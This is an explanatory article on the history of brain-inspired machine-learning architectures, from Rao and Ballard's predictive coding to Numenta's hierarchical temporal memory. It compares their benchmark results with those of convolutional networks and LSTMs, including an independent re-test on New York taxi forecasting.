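# Why deep learning researchers have been slow to adopt brain-inspired architectures, and how those architectures have performed

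## What is being compared: deep networks and models of the cortex

A brain-inspired architecture is a machine-learning system whose structure or learning rule comes from a theory of how the brain works. Researchers have proposed many since 1999, most of them modelled on the cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain on which perception and thought largely depend. Few machine-learning researchers have adopted them. Most work with deep networks, models made of many layers of simple units. They train these networks by backpropagation, a method that carries the error at the output back through the layers to correct each connection. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, calls backpropagation the standard way to train the networks behind modern AI, including large language models.

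Deep networks began as brain models. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that a neuron works like a logic device, either on or off, and that a network of such devices can calculate (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, 2025). Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron followed in the late 1950s, with connections that a machine could adjust from examples. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) points out that both models left out most of what a real neuron does, including its changing voltage and its brief electrical pulses, or spikes. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) credits much of deep learning's success to the features it kept from the brain: units that pass signals, a non-linear response in each unit, and layers that build complex features out of simple ones.

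### Deep networks and backpropagation

Each unit in a deep network takes the outputs of the units in the layer below, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One popular function outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The top layer gives the answer, such as a score for each kind of object a photograph might show. Everything the network learns is stored in the weights. In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of them.

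Training requires a measure of the network's error, called the loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. The learning procedure calculates how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The hard part is credit assignment, or working out how much each weight contributed to an error, because the training examples give the right answers only for the output units and not for the hidden units between input and output.

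A network with one input, two hidden units A and B, and one output is enough to show how backpropagation solves this. The input is 1, and its weights to A and B are 0.5 and 0.2, so their activities are also 0.5 and 0.2. (Both are positive, so the non-linear function doesn't change them.) The weights from A and B to the output are 2 and −1, so the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is 0.2 below the desired output of 1.

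Backpropagation corrects each upper weight in proportion to the shortfall times the activity of the hidden unit below it, which gives 0.1 for A (0.2 × 0.5) and 0.04 for B (0.2 × 0.2). For the lower weights, it first computes an error for each hidden unit by multiplying the shortfall by the weight that links the unit to the output. The error is 0.4 for A and −0.2 for B, meaning that the output would have been closer to the target if A had been more active and B less active. These errors, multiplied by the input, are the corrections for the lower weights. If every weight moves by a tenth of its correction, the same input produces an output of about 0.91.

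In a deeper network, the calculation repeats from layer to layer, with each layer's errors calculated from those in the layer above. One backward sweep gives a correction for every weight. In practice, researchers average the corrections over a small batch of examples, change the weights, and repeat with the next batch. They then measure the trained network's performance on a test set of examples not used in training.

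### Convolutional networks and the three image benchmarks

The convolutional network is the most important deep network for images in this history. Each unit in its lower layers connects only to a small patch of the image. Units at different positions share the same weights, so a detector for a slanted edge, for example, works anywhere in the image. Pooling units then take the strongest response in a small neighbourhood, which makes the network tolerant of small shifts. As these steps repeat, the network detects edges, then motifs, then parts of objects.

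LeCun and colleagues trace the convolution and pooling layers directly to the simple and complex cells neuroscientists had described in the visual cortex. An earlier model, the neocognitron, had a similar structure but lacked a method like backpropagation to train all its layers together to produce the right answer. The convolutional network therefore combines a structure from the brain with a learning method from calculus.

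Researchers usually compare such systems on benchmarks, fixed datasets or tasks with a scoring rule. Three image benchmarks come up again and again.

MNIST, the easiest of these benchmarks, has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists results for dozens of methods. A classifier with a single layer of weights gets 12% of the test digits wrong. Matching each new digit to the most similar stored ones, which involves hardly any learning, gets 5% wrong. An early convolutional network reduced the error to 0.95%, and a committee of 35 convolutional networks reached 0.23% in 2012. A new method that classifies 98% of the test digits correctly has shown little more than that it can match an ordinary small network.

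CIFAR-10 is clearly harder. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane and truck. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky reports a baseline error rate of 18% for a convolutional network, or 11% when the training set also includes altered copies of the images.

ImageNet is much larger again, with over 14 million images, but the name usually refers to the part used for an annual contest, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The organisers withheld the test labels and scored entries on their own server (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The usual score is top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label is missing from a program's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error was 28.2% in 2010. A convolutional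 network cut it to 16.4% in 2012, and by 2017 it had fallen to 2.25%, against about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

All three benchmarks measure one skill, naming the object in a still picture after training on labelled examples. They don't measure energy efficiency or the ability to learn continuously from experience.

### The cortex as modellers use it

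Modellers work with a simplified cortex, which has six layers of cells and a typical route for signals through them. *Expanding connectomics to the laminar level* describes the basic route, which neuroscientists call the canonical microcircuit. Input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses, arrives in layer 4, passes up to layers 2 and 3, and then goes down to layers 5 and 6.

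Many modellers also treat the cortex as one small repeated unit, the cortical column. Vernon Mountcastle introduced the term in the 1950s after finding that cells stacked vertically in the touch area of the cat's cortex responded alike. The idea appeals to engineers because they would need to understand only one module and could then copy it. It underlies hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), the family of algorithms that Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and the company Numenta developed. However, Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, report that critics regard the column as a structure without a function, and that some want to retire the concept or replace it with the canonical microcircuit.

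On a larger scale, the human cortex has dozens of areas in a rough hierarchy. Feedforward connections run from areas near the senses to more distant ones and end mainly in layer 4. Feedback connections run the other way and avoid layer 4, as *Revealing the Computational Meaning of Neocortical Interarea Signals* describes. According to *The connections of neocortical pyramidal cells*, a cell of the most common type receives roughly 10,000 connections from its neighbours, several thousand from the area below, and thousands more from areas above. Of these three kinds, a standard convolutional network uses only the connections from below when it classifies a picture. The cortical hierarchy is also loose. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, stress that many connections in the monkey visual cortex link areas that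 are not neighbours.

Two more features of the cortex recur in brain-inspired designs. First, its activity is sparse, with only a small share of cells active at any moment. Second, it learns through changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons, in response to signals present at each synapse. In Hebbian learning, the textbook example, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The machine-learning equivalent of this synaptic learning is called a local learning rule, which changes a connection using only signals available there or in adjacent layers.

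The purpose of all the feedback remains an open question. *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route* lists several possible functions, including sharpening signals, supplying context and helping to form predictions. The last of these gave rise to hierarchical predictive cortical models, in which each higher area predicts the activity of the area below, the lower area sends back the prediction error, and learning reduces that error over time. Predictive coding is the best-known version, both as a theory of the brain and as an algorithm.

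There is some evidence that the cortex learns by prediction. Max and colleagues cite responses to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and say that cells in layers 2 and 3 probably carry the error. But a neuron can respond to surprise without the whole cortex learning by prediction, and the idea that particular layers carry predictions and errors is still a proposal.

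### Why backpropagation looks unlike a brain

The small network above illustrates the two main objections. To correct the weight from the input to A, backpropagation needed both the error at the output and the weight on a different connection, the one from A upwards. In a deep network, the correction to a weight in a low layer depends on everything downstream of it. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) describes this lack of locally represented errors as historically a major criticism, because real synapses change only in response to local signals.

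The other objection is that the backward sweep reused the weights, 2 and −1, that had carried signals forward. A synapse carries signals in only one direction, so a brain would need a separate set of return connections with matching strengths, and would have to keep the two sets matched as it learned. This is the weight transport problem, which *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) traces to papers by Stephen Grossberg in 1987 and Francis Crick in 1989. Whittington and Bogacz note that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always, and that even when they do, no obvious mechanism would keep the strengths equal. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) says such symmetric wiring "is thought to be impossible in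 the brain", though its experiments question whether learning needs it. Papers on alternative training methods, such as *FFR* (2026), still open with both objections.

Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged in 1986 that backpropagation was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", and suggested looking for more plausible ways to do the same job. Some neuroscientists now think the brain may do something close to it. Whittington and Bogacz review models that approximate backpropagation using only local changes at the synapse, and they reject the old view that the algorithm is too complicated for a brain. The objections therefore apply more to the textbook procedure than to similar ones.

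The dependence on distant signals also has practical drawbacks, which matter even though a computer has no need to learn as a brain does. Innocenti notes that the computer must store the results of the whole forward pass until the errors come back, and that the layers cannot all learn at once. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists the possible benefits of a local rule on suitable hardware: layers that update in parallel, less communication between them and perhaps lower energy use.

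### Three meanings of "brain-inspired"

"Brain-inspired" can describe a system's architecture, learning rule or hardware, and a system can borrow any of these from the brain without the others. A convolutional network takes its architecture from the visual cortex and learns by backpropagation. A predictive coding network can have the same layers as an ordinary deep network and differ only in how it learns. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's sparse, spike-based signalling in hardware, but engineers still have to choose how to train the networks that run on them.

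Al Mubasher and Awad surveyed neural models and found that architectures have diversified far more than training methods. The largest systems still learn by backpropagation or a closely related method. Even for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses as neurons do, researchers who want to build large ones mostly use a mathematical stand-in for the pulse so that backpropagation works. A bad score for one brain-inspired system may therefore be no guide to how another will perform, and a cortical wiring plan that fails under a weak learning rule may still be sound.

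Researchers have offered several explanations for the slow adoption, and more than one of them may hold:

- Brain-inspired methods do worse on benchmarks, and *Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites 2018 work, the year of *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), for the finding that biologically motivated algorithms generally struggle beyond simple ones.
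- They become too costly or too unstable as networks grow, a difficulty that Innocenti describes for local learning in networks of more than ten layers and on datasets the size of ImageNet.
- Today's chips and software suit the dense, regular arithmetic of backpropagation, so that it wins what Al Mubasher and Awad, borrowing a phrase, call the "hardware lottery".
- Their supporters have yet to demonstrate a useful task that a brain-inspired system can do and a deep network cannot.
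- Neuroscientists do not know enough about how the brain computes for anyone to copy it well, which is how Etter reads many of the failed attempts.
- The tests were unfair, according to some defenders, because the benchmarks measured skills that these systems were not built for.
- Too few people, with too little computing power, have worked on the alternatives for anyone to know how good they could be.

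## From cortical theory to the ImageNet test, 1999 to 2014

One of the first hierarchical predictive models of the cortex to work as a computer simulation came from neuroscience. In January 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard used it to explain a puzzling property of cells in the visual cortex, called endstopping. Many of these cells respond strongly to a short line at a particular angle within their receptive field, the small part of the visual field that drives them. When the line extends past the receptive field, the response weakens or stops, even though the line still fills the receptive field. Rao and Ballard proposed that the cells signal prediction errors, whereas some neuroscientists had thought they detected curves or corners.

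Their network had two levels above the image. At the first level, three modules, each with 32 units, analysed overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A single module of 128 units at the second level covered all three patches. Each level sent a prediction to the level below, and the error came back up. For each new image, the units first adjusted their activities until the predictions were as accurate as possible, a process now known as settling. Then the weights changed slightly to reduce future errors on similar images.

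Both steps reduced the same quantity. In the simplest version it was

E = |I − Ur|²/σ₁² + |r − p|²/σ₂² + penalties

where I is the image patch, r the activities at the first level, U the weights that turn those activities into a predicted image, and p the second level's prediction of r. The two variances, σ₁² and σ₂², give less weight to whichever error is noisier, and the penalties discourage large activities and weights. To reduce E, a unit needed only signals from its own level and the levels next to it, so this was a local learning rule.

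Rao and Ballard trained the network on several thousand unlabeled patches from five photographs of natural scenes. The first-level weights came to resemble the edges and bars that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Rao and Ballard then showed the network dark bars of different lengths and recorded the 32 units that carried errors in the central module. In 28 of them, the response fell by more than half as the bar grew. Without feedback from the second level, only five still behaved this way. A short edge in a natural scene is usually part of a longer one, so the second level had learned to predict long bars well and isolated short ones badly, which is why the errors shrank as the bar grew.

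The model reproduced other effects of the surroundings. One error unit responded strongly to a patch of stripes. Matching stripes around the patch cut that response by 85%, and stripes at a different angle raised it by 19%. The model's curves for bar length also closely resembled recordings from a cat's visual cortex. These results show that prediction is enough to produce such effects, though the brain may produce them differently. Rao and Ballard accepted that sideways connections within one visual area could account for some of them.

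Rao and Ballard's result was about neurons, and its first readers took it that way. *Predicting the visual world* (Koch and Poggio, 1999), a commentary published the same month, described predictive coding as a scheme that passes on only the unexpected features of the input, and Rao and Ballard's work as an application of it to receptive fields. Rao and Ballard did not use their network to classify anything or compare it with any other learning method, so the paper gave engineers no score to beat. They also left out the part of their theory that dealt with time, because still images were enough for their purpose.

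### Hawkins's theory of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, wanted to build machines based on a general theory of intelligence centred on prediction over time. In 2002 he started a research institute devoted to the theory of the cortex. *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with Sandra Blakeslee, argues that prediction is the main function of the cortex and the foundation of intelligence.

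Hawkins's best-known illustration is a thought experiment about a front door. While you are out, somebody moves the knob by an inch or makes the door heavier, and you notice as soon as you try to open it. A programmer might have a computer detect the change by checking a stored list of the door's properties, but the list would never end, and neurons are too slow to work through it. Hawkins proposed that every region of the cortex constantly predicts what it is about to sense, and that a failed prediction draws attention.

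According to the book, the cortex relies on a memory that stores patterns in sequences, recalls a whole pattern from a part, and is arranged in a hierarchy to predict in this way. The memory also stores patterns in an invariant form, which stays the same when an object moves, turns or changes size. People remember the intervals between a melody's notes, for example, so they recognise the tune in any key. If the last note was C and the next interval is a major third, the cortex can predict an E. Information about what is happening flows up the hierarchy, and expectations flow down it. The book points out that the visual cortex has at least as many feedback connections as feedforward ones, and that most scientists had long ignored the feedback connections.

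Hawkins and Blakeslee were dismissive of the neural networks of the time. They wrote that most had three rows of units, turned one static pattern into another, and did not account for time. They argued that even in a network trained by backpropagation, signals travel in only one direction after training. This description fits the small networks of the late 1980s better than it fits convolutional networks, which already had a hierarchy of layers. They acknowledged that other designs existed, but maintained that almost none tried to capture the overall structure of the cortex.

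Hawkins disagreed more deeply with researchers in AI and neural networks about how to judge a machine. They asked whether a program gave the right output. He thought this was their basic mistake, because a person can lie in the dark and understand something without doing anything. On this view, a high score is poor evidence of intelligence, and it is hard to tell whether a machine built on the theory is any good. In the book, he gives neuroscientists a list of testable predictions and admits that the framework is incomplete. He also calls the way the cortex forms invariant memories one of the biggest mysteries in science, and the first program had to solve this problem.

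Hawkins also gave a reason why academics might avoid projects like his. He observed that a few years spent on an idea that fails can end a young scientist's career, whereas people in business often succeed after earlier failures.

### How the first HTM algorithm worked

The program was largely the work of Dileep George. George and Hawkins presented an early form of it in 2005, in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Invariant Pattern Recognition in the Visual Cortex*, and their company, Numenta, developed it as hierarchical temporal memory. It is based on the idea that if one pattern regularly follows another within a moment, the two are probably views of the same thing, even if they share hardly any pixels.

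Maltoni (2011), in *Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, describes the procedure in enough detail to follow. For an image of 16 by 16 pixels, the network is a three-level tree. Sixteen nodes at the bottom each cover a square of 4 by 4 pixels, four nodes above them each combine four of the lower ones, and a single node at the top classifies the object. The levels are trained one at a time, from the bottom up.

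1. **Storing patterns.** The program slides each training picture across the field of view, a pixel at a time, to make a kind of film. When a bottom node meets a patch that differs enough from everything it has stored, it stores the patch as a new pattern.
2. **Counting what follows what.** The node keeps a table with a row and a column for every stored pattern. Each time one pattern comes directly after another, the matching cell goes up by one. A thin vertical line that moves one pixel to the right shares no dark pixels with its old position, yet the two patterns follow each other often, so their count is high.
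3. **Grouping.** Starting from the pattern with the strongest links, the program gathers the patterns most often seen next to it in time, then their neighbours, until the group is full or the links run out. It repeats this with the patterns left over. In one of Maltoni's networks, the result was a group of horizontal bars at different heights, a group of vertical bars, and a separate group for each of four kinds of corner. No one had told the program about bars or corners.
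4. **Moving up a level.** A node at the next level stores combinations of groups, such as group 5 in its first child node, group 3 in the second and group 1 in the other two. It then counts and groups these combinations in the same way. Only the top node uses labels. It records how often each combination occurs with each kind of object.

To recognise a new picture, the network passes probabilities upwards. A bottom node compares its patch with every stored pattern, and the match weakens quickly with distance d, as exp(−d²/σ²). The node adds up the matches in each group, giving more weight to patterns that are common in that group, and sends the totals to its parent. For each combination of groups it has stored, the parent multiplies its children's totals for those groups. In Maltoni's example, the four totals for the combination above are 0.23, 0.18, 0.90 and 0.10. Their product is 0.0037,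 which matters only relative to the products for other combinations. The top node uses Bayes' rule to turn the results into a probability for each class.

In the full design, beliefs also travel downwards. A node multiplies the evidence from below by the expectation from above. Suppose a smudged patch fits a corner and a bar equally well, but the higher levels have classified the picture as a square, which makes a corner four times as likely as a bar. The node then gives the corner a probability of 80%. George and Hawkins (2009), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, describe each node as a detector of simultaneous events combined with a set of Markov chains, models in which the present pattern determines the probabilities for the next. They used the equations and anatomical data to propose a circuit for the cortex, which they also applied to subjective contours,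 the edges people see in some drawings where no line exists.

The image tests used much less than this. Maltoni notes that most of HTM's practical results up to 2011 came from the upward pass alone, and his own did too. His program also merged the count for "A then B" with the count for "B then A", so the groups kept no record of order. It used time to form the groups during training, but the finished classifier processed a still picture without prediction or feedback. The two features Hawkins considered most important therefore contributed little or nothing to these scores.

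The remaining system resembled a convolutional network more than the theory might suggest. Maltoni places both in one family, whose members alternate between detecting features and pooling them. HTM's bottom nodes also shared their stored patterns across the image, much as a convolutional network shares its weights. But HTM learned from movement which patterns to pool, whereas a convolutional network pools over neighbouring positions by a fixed rule.

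### Scores on digits and line drawings

An early independent test came from Bruce Bobier at the University of Guelph. Bobier (2007), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition using Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, ran Numenta's software on the USPS digits, a US Postal Service collection with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. The best network classified 1,932 test digits correctly, or 96.26%. (A table in the paper gives 92.26%, which does not match that count and looks like a misprint.)

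Bobier tried seven combinations of settings, which scored between 87.39% and 96.26%, and picked the best by its score on the test images. A fresh set of digits would probably have given a lower result. Numenta's program accepted only black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, so Bobier had to convert the originals, which are grey-scale and 16 by 16. Five other methods that Bobier lists scored from 96.05% to 98.9% on the grey-scale versions, which puts HTM's best score near the bottom of the range for ordinary methods, though the images were not identical.

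Bobier's practical troubles may have discouraged other researchers as much as the score, which was only respectable. One training run took 7 to 14 hours on a laptop. The software needed particular versions of the operating system and of Python, and none of the computers available to the university's computer science graduate students met its requirements.

Davide Maltoni, at the University of Bologna, made a much more thorough comparison. He rewrote HTM from scratch and improved it by letting a pattern belong to several groups and by finding more stable groups. He then tested it against LeNet-5, a convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues had designed for reading characters. The test images came from USPS, from a set of printed digits that he rotated and rescaled, and from a set of small line drawings of letters, animals and objects. In another version of HTM, neighbouring nodes overlapped,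 covering some of the same pixels.

| Test set | Training images | LeNet-5 | HTM | HTM with overlapping nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS digits | 100 | 83.53% | 84.11% | 89.29% |
| USPS digits | 1,000 | 94.42% | 93.42% | 95.67% |
| USPS digits | 7,291 | 96.36% | 95.57% | 97.06% |
| Printed digits | 50 | 67.28% | 71.37% | 73.39% |
| Printed digits | 250 | 89.17% | 94.61% | 97.06% |
| Line drawings, 8 classes | 100 | 55.25% | 84.20% | 85.50% |
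| Line drawings, 48 classes | 453 | 21.02% | 71.08% | 73.36% |

*Share of test images classified correctly, from Maltoni.*

HTM and LeNet-5 had close results on the full USPS set, the only one of the three in wide use as a benchmark. Without Maltoni's improvements, HTM scored 93.32%, less than the 94.42% he got by simply matching each digit to the most similar stored one. With the improvements, it still trailed LeNet-5. The overlapping version correctly classified about 14 more of the 2,007 digits than LeNet-5, but it took nearly six hours to train, compared with 37 minutes for LeNet-5, and its stored data took up 33 megabytes, compared with 0.4.

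HTM did better on the other two sets, and on the line drawings it won by an enormous margin. To keep the comparison fair, Maltoni trained LeNet-5 on the same shifted copies of the pictures and stopped its training when it did best on the test images, which if anything favoured LeNet-5. But the drawings came from George's doctoral work and Numenta's website, which gave HTM an advantage. LeNet-5 also classified only 89% of its own training drawings correctly and did worse on the test than simple matching, so a network designed for digits may have been poorly suited to the task. The results suggest that the first HTM could learn well from a few hundred clean, simple pictures. This was a real but narrow strength, since none of the images was larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

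Maltoni himself named scalability as the most evident weakness. When the USPS training set grew from 1,000 images to 7,291, the number of combinations stored at the top grew from 4,316 to 30,936, almost exactly in proportion. LeNet-5 had about 51,000 weights regardless of how many digits it was trained on. The method scaled poorly because each combination stored at the higher levels represented only one or very few variations of an object. With n units, such a scheme can represent about n patterns, while a code that uses the units in combination could in principle represent up to 2ⁿ.

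An early enthusiast anticipated this problem in a 2007 blog post, *A respectful critique of the Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) concept*, which examines Numenta's demonstration on line drawings. A black-and-white square of 4 by 4 pixels can hold 65,536 different patterns, but these tidy drawings produced only about 150. The post predicts that curves, dirt, shades of grey and colour would quickly create too many patterns for the method to store. Maltoni's figures give this limited support. His bottom nodes stored 173 patterns for the full set of line drawings and 4,474 for the grey-scale digits, even after he had merged near-duplicates among the digit patterns.

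In 2011 Maltoni still planned to test HTM on standard sets of photographs. By then Hawkins was developing a replacement algorithm, HTM sequence memory, and George had left Numenta to found Vicarious.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network now called AlexNet, which changed researchers' minds about such networks. It cut the top-5 error to 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team, which used features designed largely by hand.

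AlexNet contained little new theory. It shared LeNet-5's basic design and training method, but it was far larger and ran on graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that also suit the arithmetic. The result showed that a network could learn better features for ordinary photographs than experts could design, and that an old method kept improving with more data and computing power. The first HTM looked weakest at this kind of scaling because its memory grew in step with its training set, which made it poorly suited to a contest with over a million photographs.

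It also raised the standard of proof. Digit sets were small and nearly solved, and researchers could prepare them in their own way, as Bobier did, or choose their settings by the test scores. ImageNet's withheld test labels left far less room for this, and the winning margin was far too large to explain by careful tuning. After 2012, anyone with a new theory of vision could expect to be asked about its ImageNet error, and a good score on digits was no longer enough. AlexNet had neither feedback nor prediction, so it didn't test those ideas, but it showed that a network could do very well on this task without them.

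### LeCun's verdict on HTM

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and New York University, stated the new standard on 15 May 2014, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection on the machine-learning blog FastML, includes several answers about Hawkins and Numenta.

LeCun agreed with Hawkins's general approach and wrote that Hawkins "has the right intuition and the right philosophy". He expected future AI systems to be hierarchical and to use prediction over time, and said that he and others had held similar ideas for decades. He thought the hard part was turning these ideas into working programs, and that Hawkins and George had greatly underestimated the difficulty. As far as he could tell, nobody had shown HTM to be "anywhere close to state of the art on any serious task". He attributed HTM's publicity to Hawkins's fame in Silicon Valley,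 and was no less critical of Vicarious. If people claimed to have built a system that works like the brain, he advised readers to "ask them what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet."

He also asked whether the algorithm minimised an objective function, a single measure like the loss in backpropagation. The first HTM had no such measure for the network as a whole. Each node stored patterns, counted successions and formed groups, and the algorithm measured how well a group held together in time. But a bottom node received no signal about whether its groups helped the top node identify the object, and training could not go back to correct them. Numenta's engineers could adjust thresholds and try again, as Bobier did, but they had no systematic way to improve all the levels together. The objection does not apply to all brain-inspired models, since Rao and Ballard's network had an objective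 function, E, which all its levels worked to reduce.

LeCun was not a neutral judge. He had helped invent convolutional networks and create MNIST, and his methods held the records on both benchmarks he named. But his factual claim about HTM agrees with evidence from people sympathetic to it. Maltoni, who called HTM the product of "brilliant intuitions and clever engineering", had found that it performed about as well as a small convolutional network on digits, and had no results yet on photographs.

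In the same answers, as reported by FastML, he also recalled how long computer-vision researchers had ignored convolutional networks. The networks' results on the field's standard benchmarks had been "OK but not great", which he blamed on training sets that were too small. His group had record results in detecting pedestrians, faces and road signs, but few people in the field paid attention. The main vision conferences seldom accepted papers on convolutional networks until about 2013. The networks took over after ImageNet and GPUs arrived, and he concluded that "in the end people are swayed by results."

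Small data sets and slow computers had for years kept convolutional networks from showing their worth, and a supporter of HTM could hope the same was true of HTM. But even while they were neglected, convolutional networks held the record on MNIST, and one was reading bank cheques commercially from 1996. HTM had no comparable achievement in 2014, and more data made its first version bigger and slower.

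LeCun and Hawkins agreed more about where research should go than about what it had shown so far. LeCun listed learning without labels, by predicting signals that unfold over time, among the most promising topics for newcomers, and he expected researchers to eventually combine feedforward and feedback processing in one network. MNIST and ImageNet could not measure progress on prediction over time because they contain only still images. By 2014 Numenta had moved on to sequential data.

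## HTM on time series and the argument about fair benchmarks, 2014 to 2021

Numenta's second algorithm, HTM sequence memory, learns from a stream of data as it arrives and predicts what comes next. It kept the first HTM's emphasis on time but replaced almost everything else. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), who all worked at Numenta, explained how it works and tested it against other methods in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*.

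### How the choice of cell encodes context

The algorithm turns every input into a sparse distributed representation, a long row of bits with only a few switched on. In Numenta's standard network, the row has 2,048 bits, and the 40 that are on at any moment together represent the input. Two sets of 40 chosen at random share less than one bit on average (40 × 40 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.8), so the network can hold several patterns at once and still tell them apart. This code also eases the storage problem that Maltoni found in the first HTM.

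Each of the 2,048 positions is a column of 32 cells, all of which respond to the same input. The active columns therefore show what the current item is, and which cells are active within them shows what came before it.

A cell has two kinds of connection. One brings in the current input and helps to select the 40 columns. The other comes from cells elsewhere in the layer. If enough of these sideways connections carry a signal at once, the cell enters a "predictive state", in which it is ready to fire but does not yet fire. If the next input selects its column, the cell fires first and silences its neighbours that were not ready. If no cell in the column was ready, all 32 fire.

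Suppose the network receives two sequences that share a middle, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. To predict the last letter, it has to remember the first.

1. At first the network predicts nothing, so each letter activates every cell in its 40 columns, or 1,280 cells. B looks the same after A as it does after X.
2. With repetition, one set of cells in B's columns comes to represent "B after A", and another set in the same columns comes to represent "B after X". Call them B′ and B″.
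3. B′ prepares one set of cells in C's columns, C′, and B″ prepares another, C″. C′ in turn prepares the cells for D, and C″ prepares those for Y.
4. When A arrives, the chain runs through B′ and C′, and the network predicts D. When X arrives, it predicts Y. If the stream starts at B, all of B's cells fire, both chains run together, and the network predicts D and Y.

Each letter activates one of 32 cells in each of 40 columns, which gives it about 10⁶⁰ possible codes for its context. If each column had only one cell, the network could learn that C is sometimes followed by D and sometimes by Y, but it couldn't predict which would come next. This is called first-order memory because it uses only the current item.

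HTM learns by changing the sideways connections. Each has a "permanence" between 0 and 1 and carries signals only when that value is above 0.5. A new connection starts at 0.21 and gains 0.1 each time it contributes to a correct prediction, so it can carry signals after three gains. Connections that were inactive during that prediction become weaker. This local, Hebbian learning rule needs no stored training set.

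The system Numenta tested was much simpler than the theory in *On Intelligence*. It had a single layer, with no hierarchy and no feedback from higher regions. Cui and colleagues also said they had not derived the learning rule from a cost function, so LeCun's question about what HTM minimises still had no answer. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Hierarchical Temporal Memory's Spatial Pooler*, Mnatzaganian, Fokoué and Kudithipudi (2016) thought that the lack of a formal mathematical model was holding HTM back among machine-learning researchers.

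### Numenta's tests against other sequence learners

The main rival was long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. Recurrent networks feed some of their activity at each moment into the next. LSTM has gates that control how much old information it keeps, and it learns by backpropagation.

Cui and colleagues first used artificial sequences like the ones above, but longer. After each sequence they inserted a random symbol from a set of 50,000, and they didn't mark where sequences began or ended. HTM learned to predict every ending correctly after seeing each item in the stream once. An LSTM matched it only when they retrained it regularly on the last 9,000 items. Another LSTM, which updated its weights at every step, learned faster at first but never reached perfect accuracy.

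The researchers swapped the endings after 10,000 items. HTM and the continuously updated LSTM recovered quickly. The retrained LSTM took much longer because its stored data still contained the old endings. HTM also handled sequences with four possible endings, which the LSTM could not, and it lost no accuracy when the researchers deleted up to 30% of its cells.

They also reported that a random symbol inside a sequence often made HTM lose its place, and its accuracy fell to about half. HTM scored 98.4% on a standard artificial grammar test, while the LSTM scored 100%. They had tested HTM only on streams of symbols or single numbers, and did not know whether it could handle speech or video.

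Their real-world test used the number of taxi passengers in New York City in each half-hour. The task was to forecast the number two and a half hours ahead from the counts so far, the time and the day of the week. Besides the LSTM, they compared HTM with an echo state network, a recurrent network with mostly fixed random connections; an extreme learning machine, a simple feedforward network; and ARIMA, a standard statistical method. They tuned the other neural networks by hand but kept HTM's settings from the artificial task. HTM and the LSTM did about equally well, and both had much lower errors than the other three.

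The researchers then altered the data from 1 April, cutting weekday morning traffic by 20% and raising late-evening traffic by 20%. HTM's error returned to near its old level in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer. But in this test they retrained the LSTM only once a week, on the last 1,000 to 6,000 readings (three weeks to four months of data), and much of its delay came from that schedule. In the artificial test, the LSTM that updated at every step had also adapted quickly.

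### The independent taxi comparison

Jakob Struye and Steven Latré at the University of Antwerp repeated the taxi test because the only published comparison of HTM and LSTM forecasts had come from HTM's developers. *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction* (2020) reports a serious fault in the original LSTM program. Each weekly retraining wiped the network's memory, and the earlier readings weren't fed back in before forecasting resumed, so the forecasts just after each retraining were erratic. Fixing this and modernising the training cut the LSTM's error by 24%, before they searched thousands of combinations of settings.

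They measured error relative to a naive forecast that repeats the value from 24 hours earlier. A score of 1 matches the naive forecast, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| HTM, Numenta's original result | 0.455 |
| LSTM, Numenta's original result | 0.461 |
| HTM, after a small correction | 0.460 |
| HTM with its sequence memory switched off | 0.417 |
| LSTM, improved and tuned | 0.304 |
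| Simple feedforward network based on that LSTM | 0.305 |

*Errors on the New York taxi data from the 10,000th reading onwards, from Struye and Latré.*

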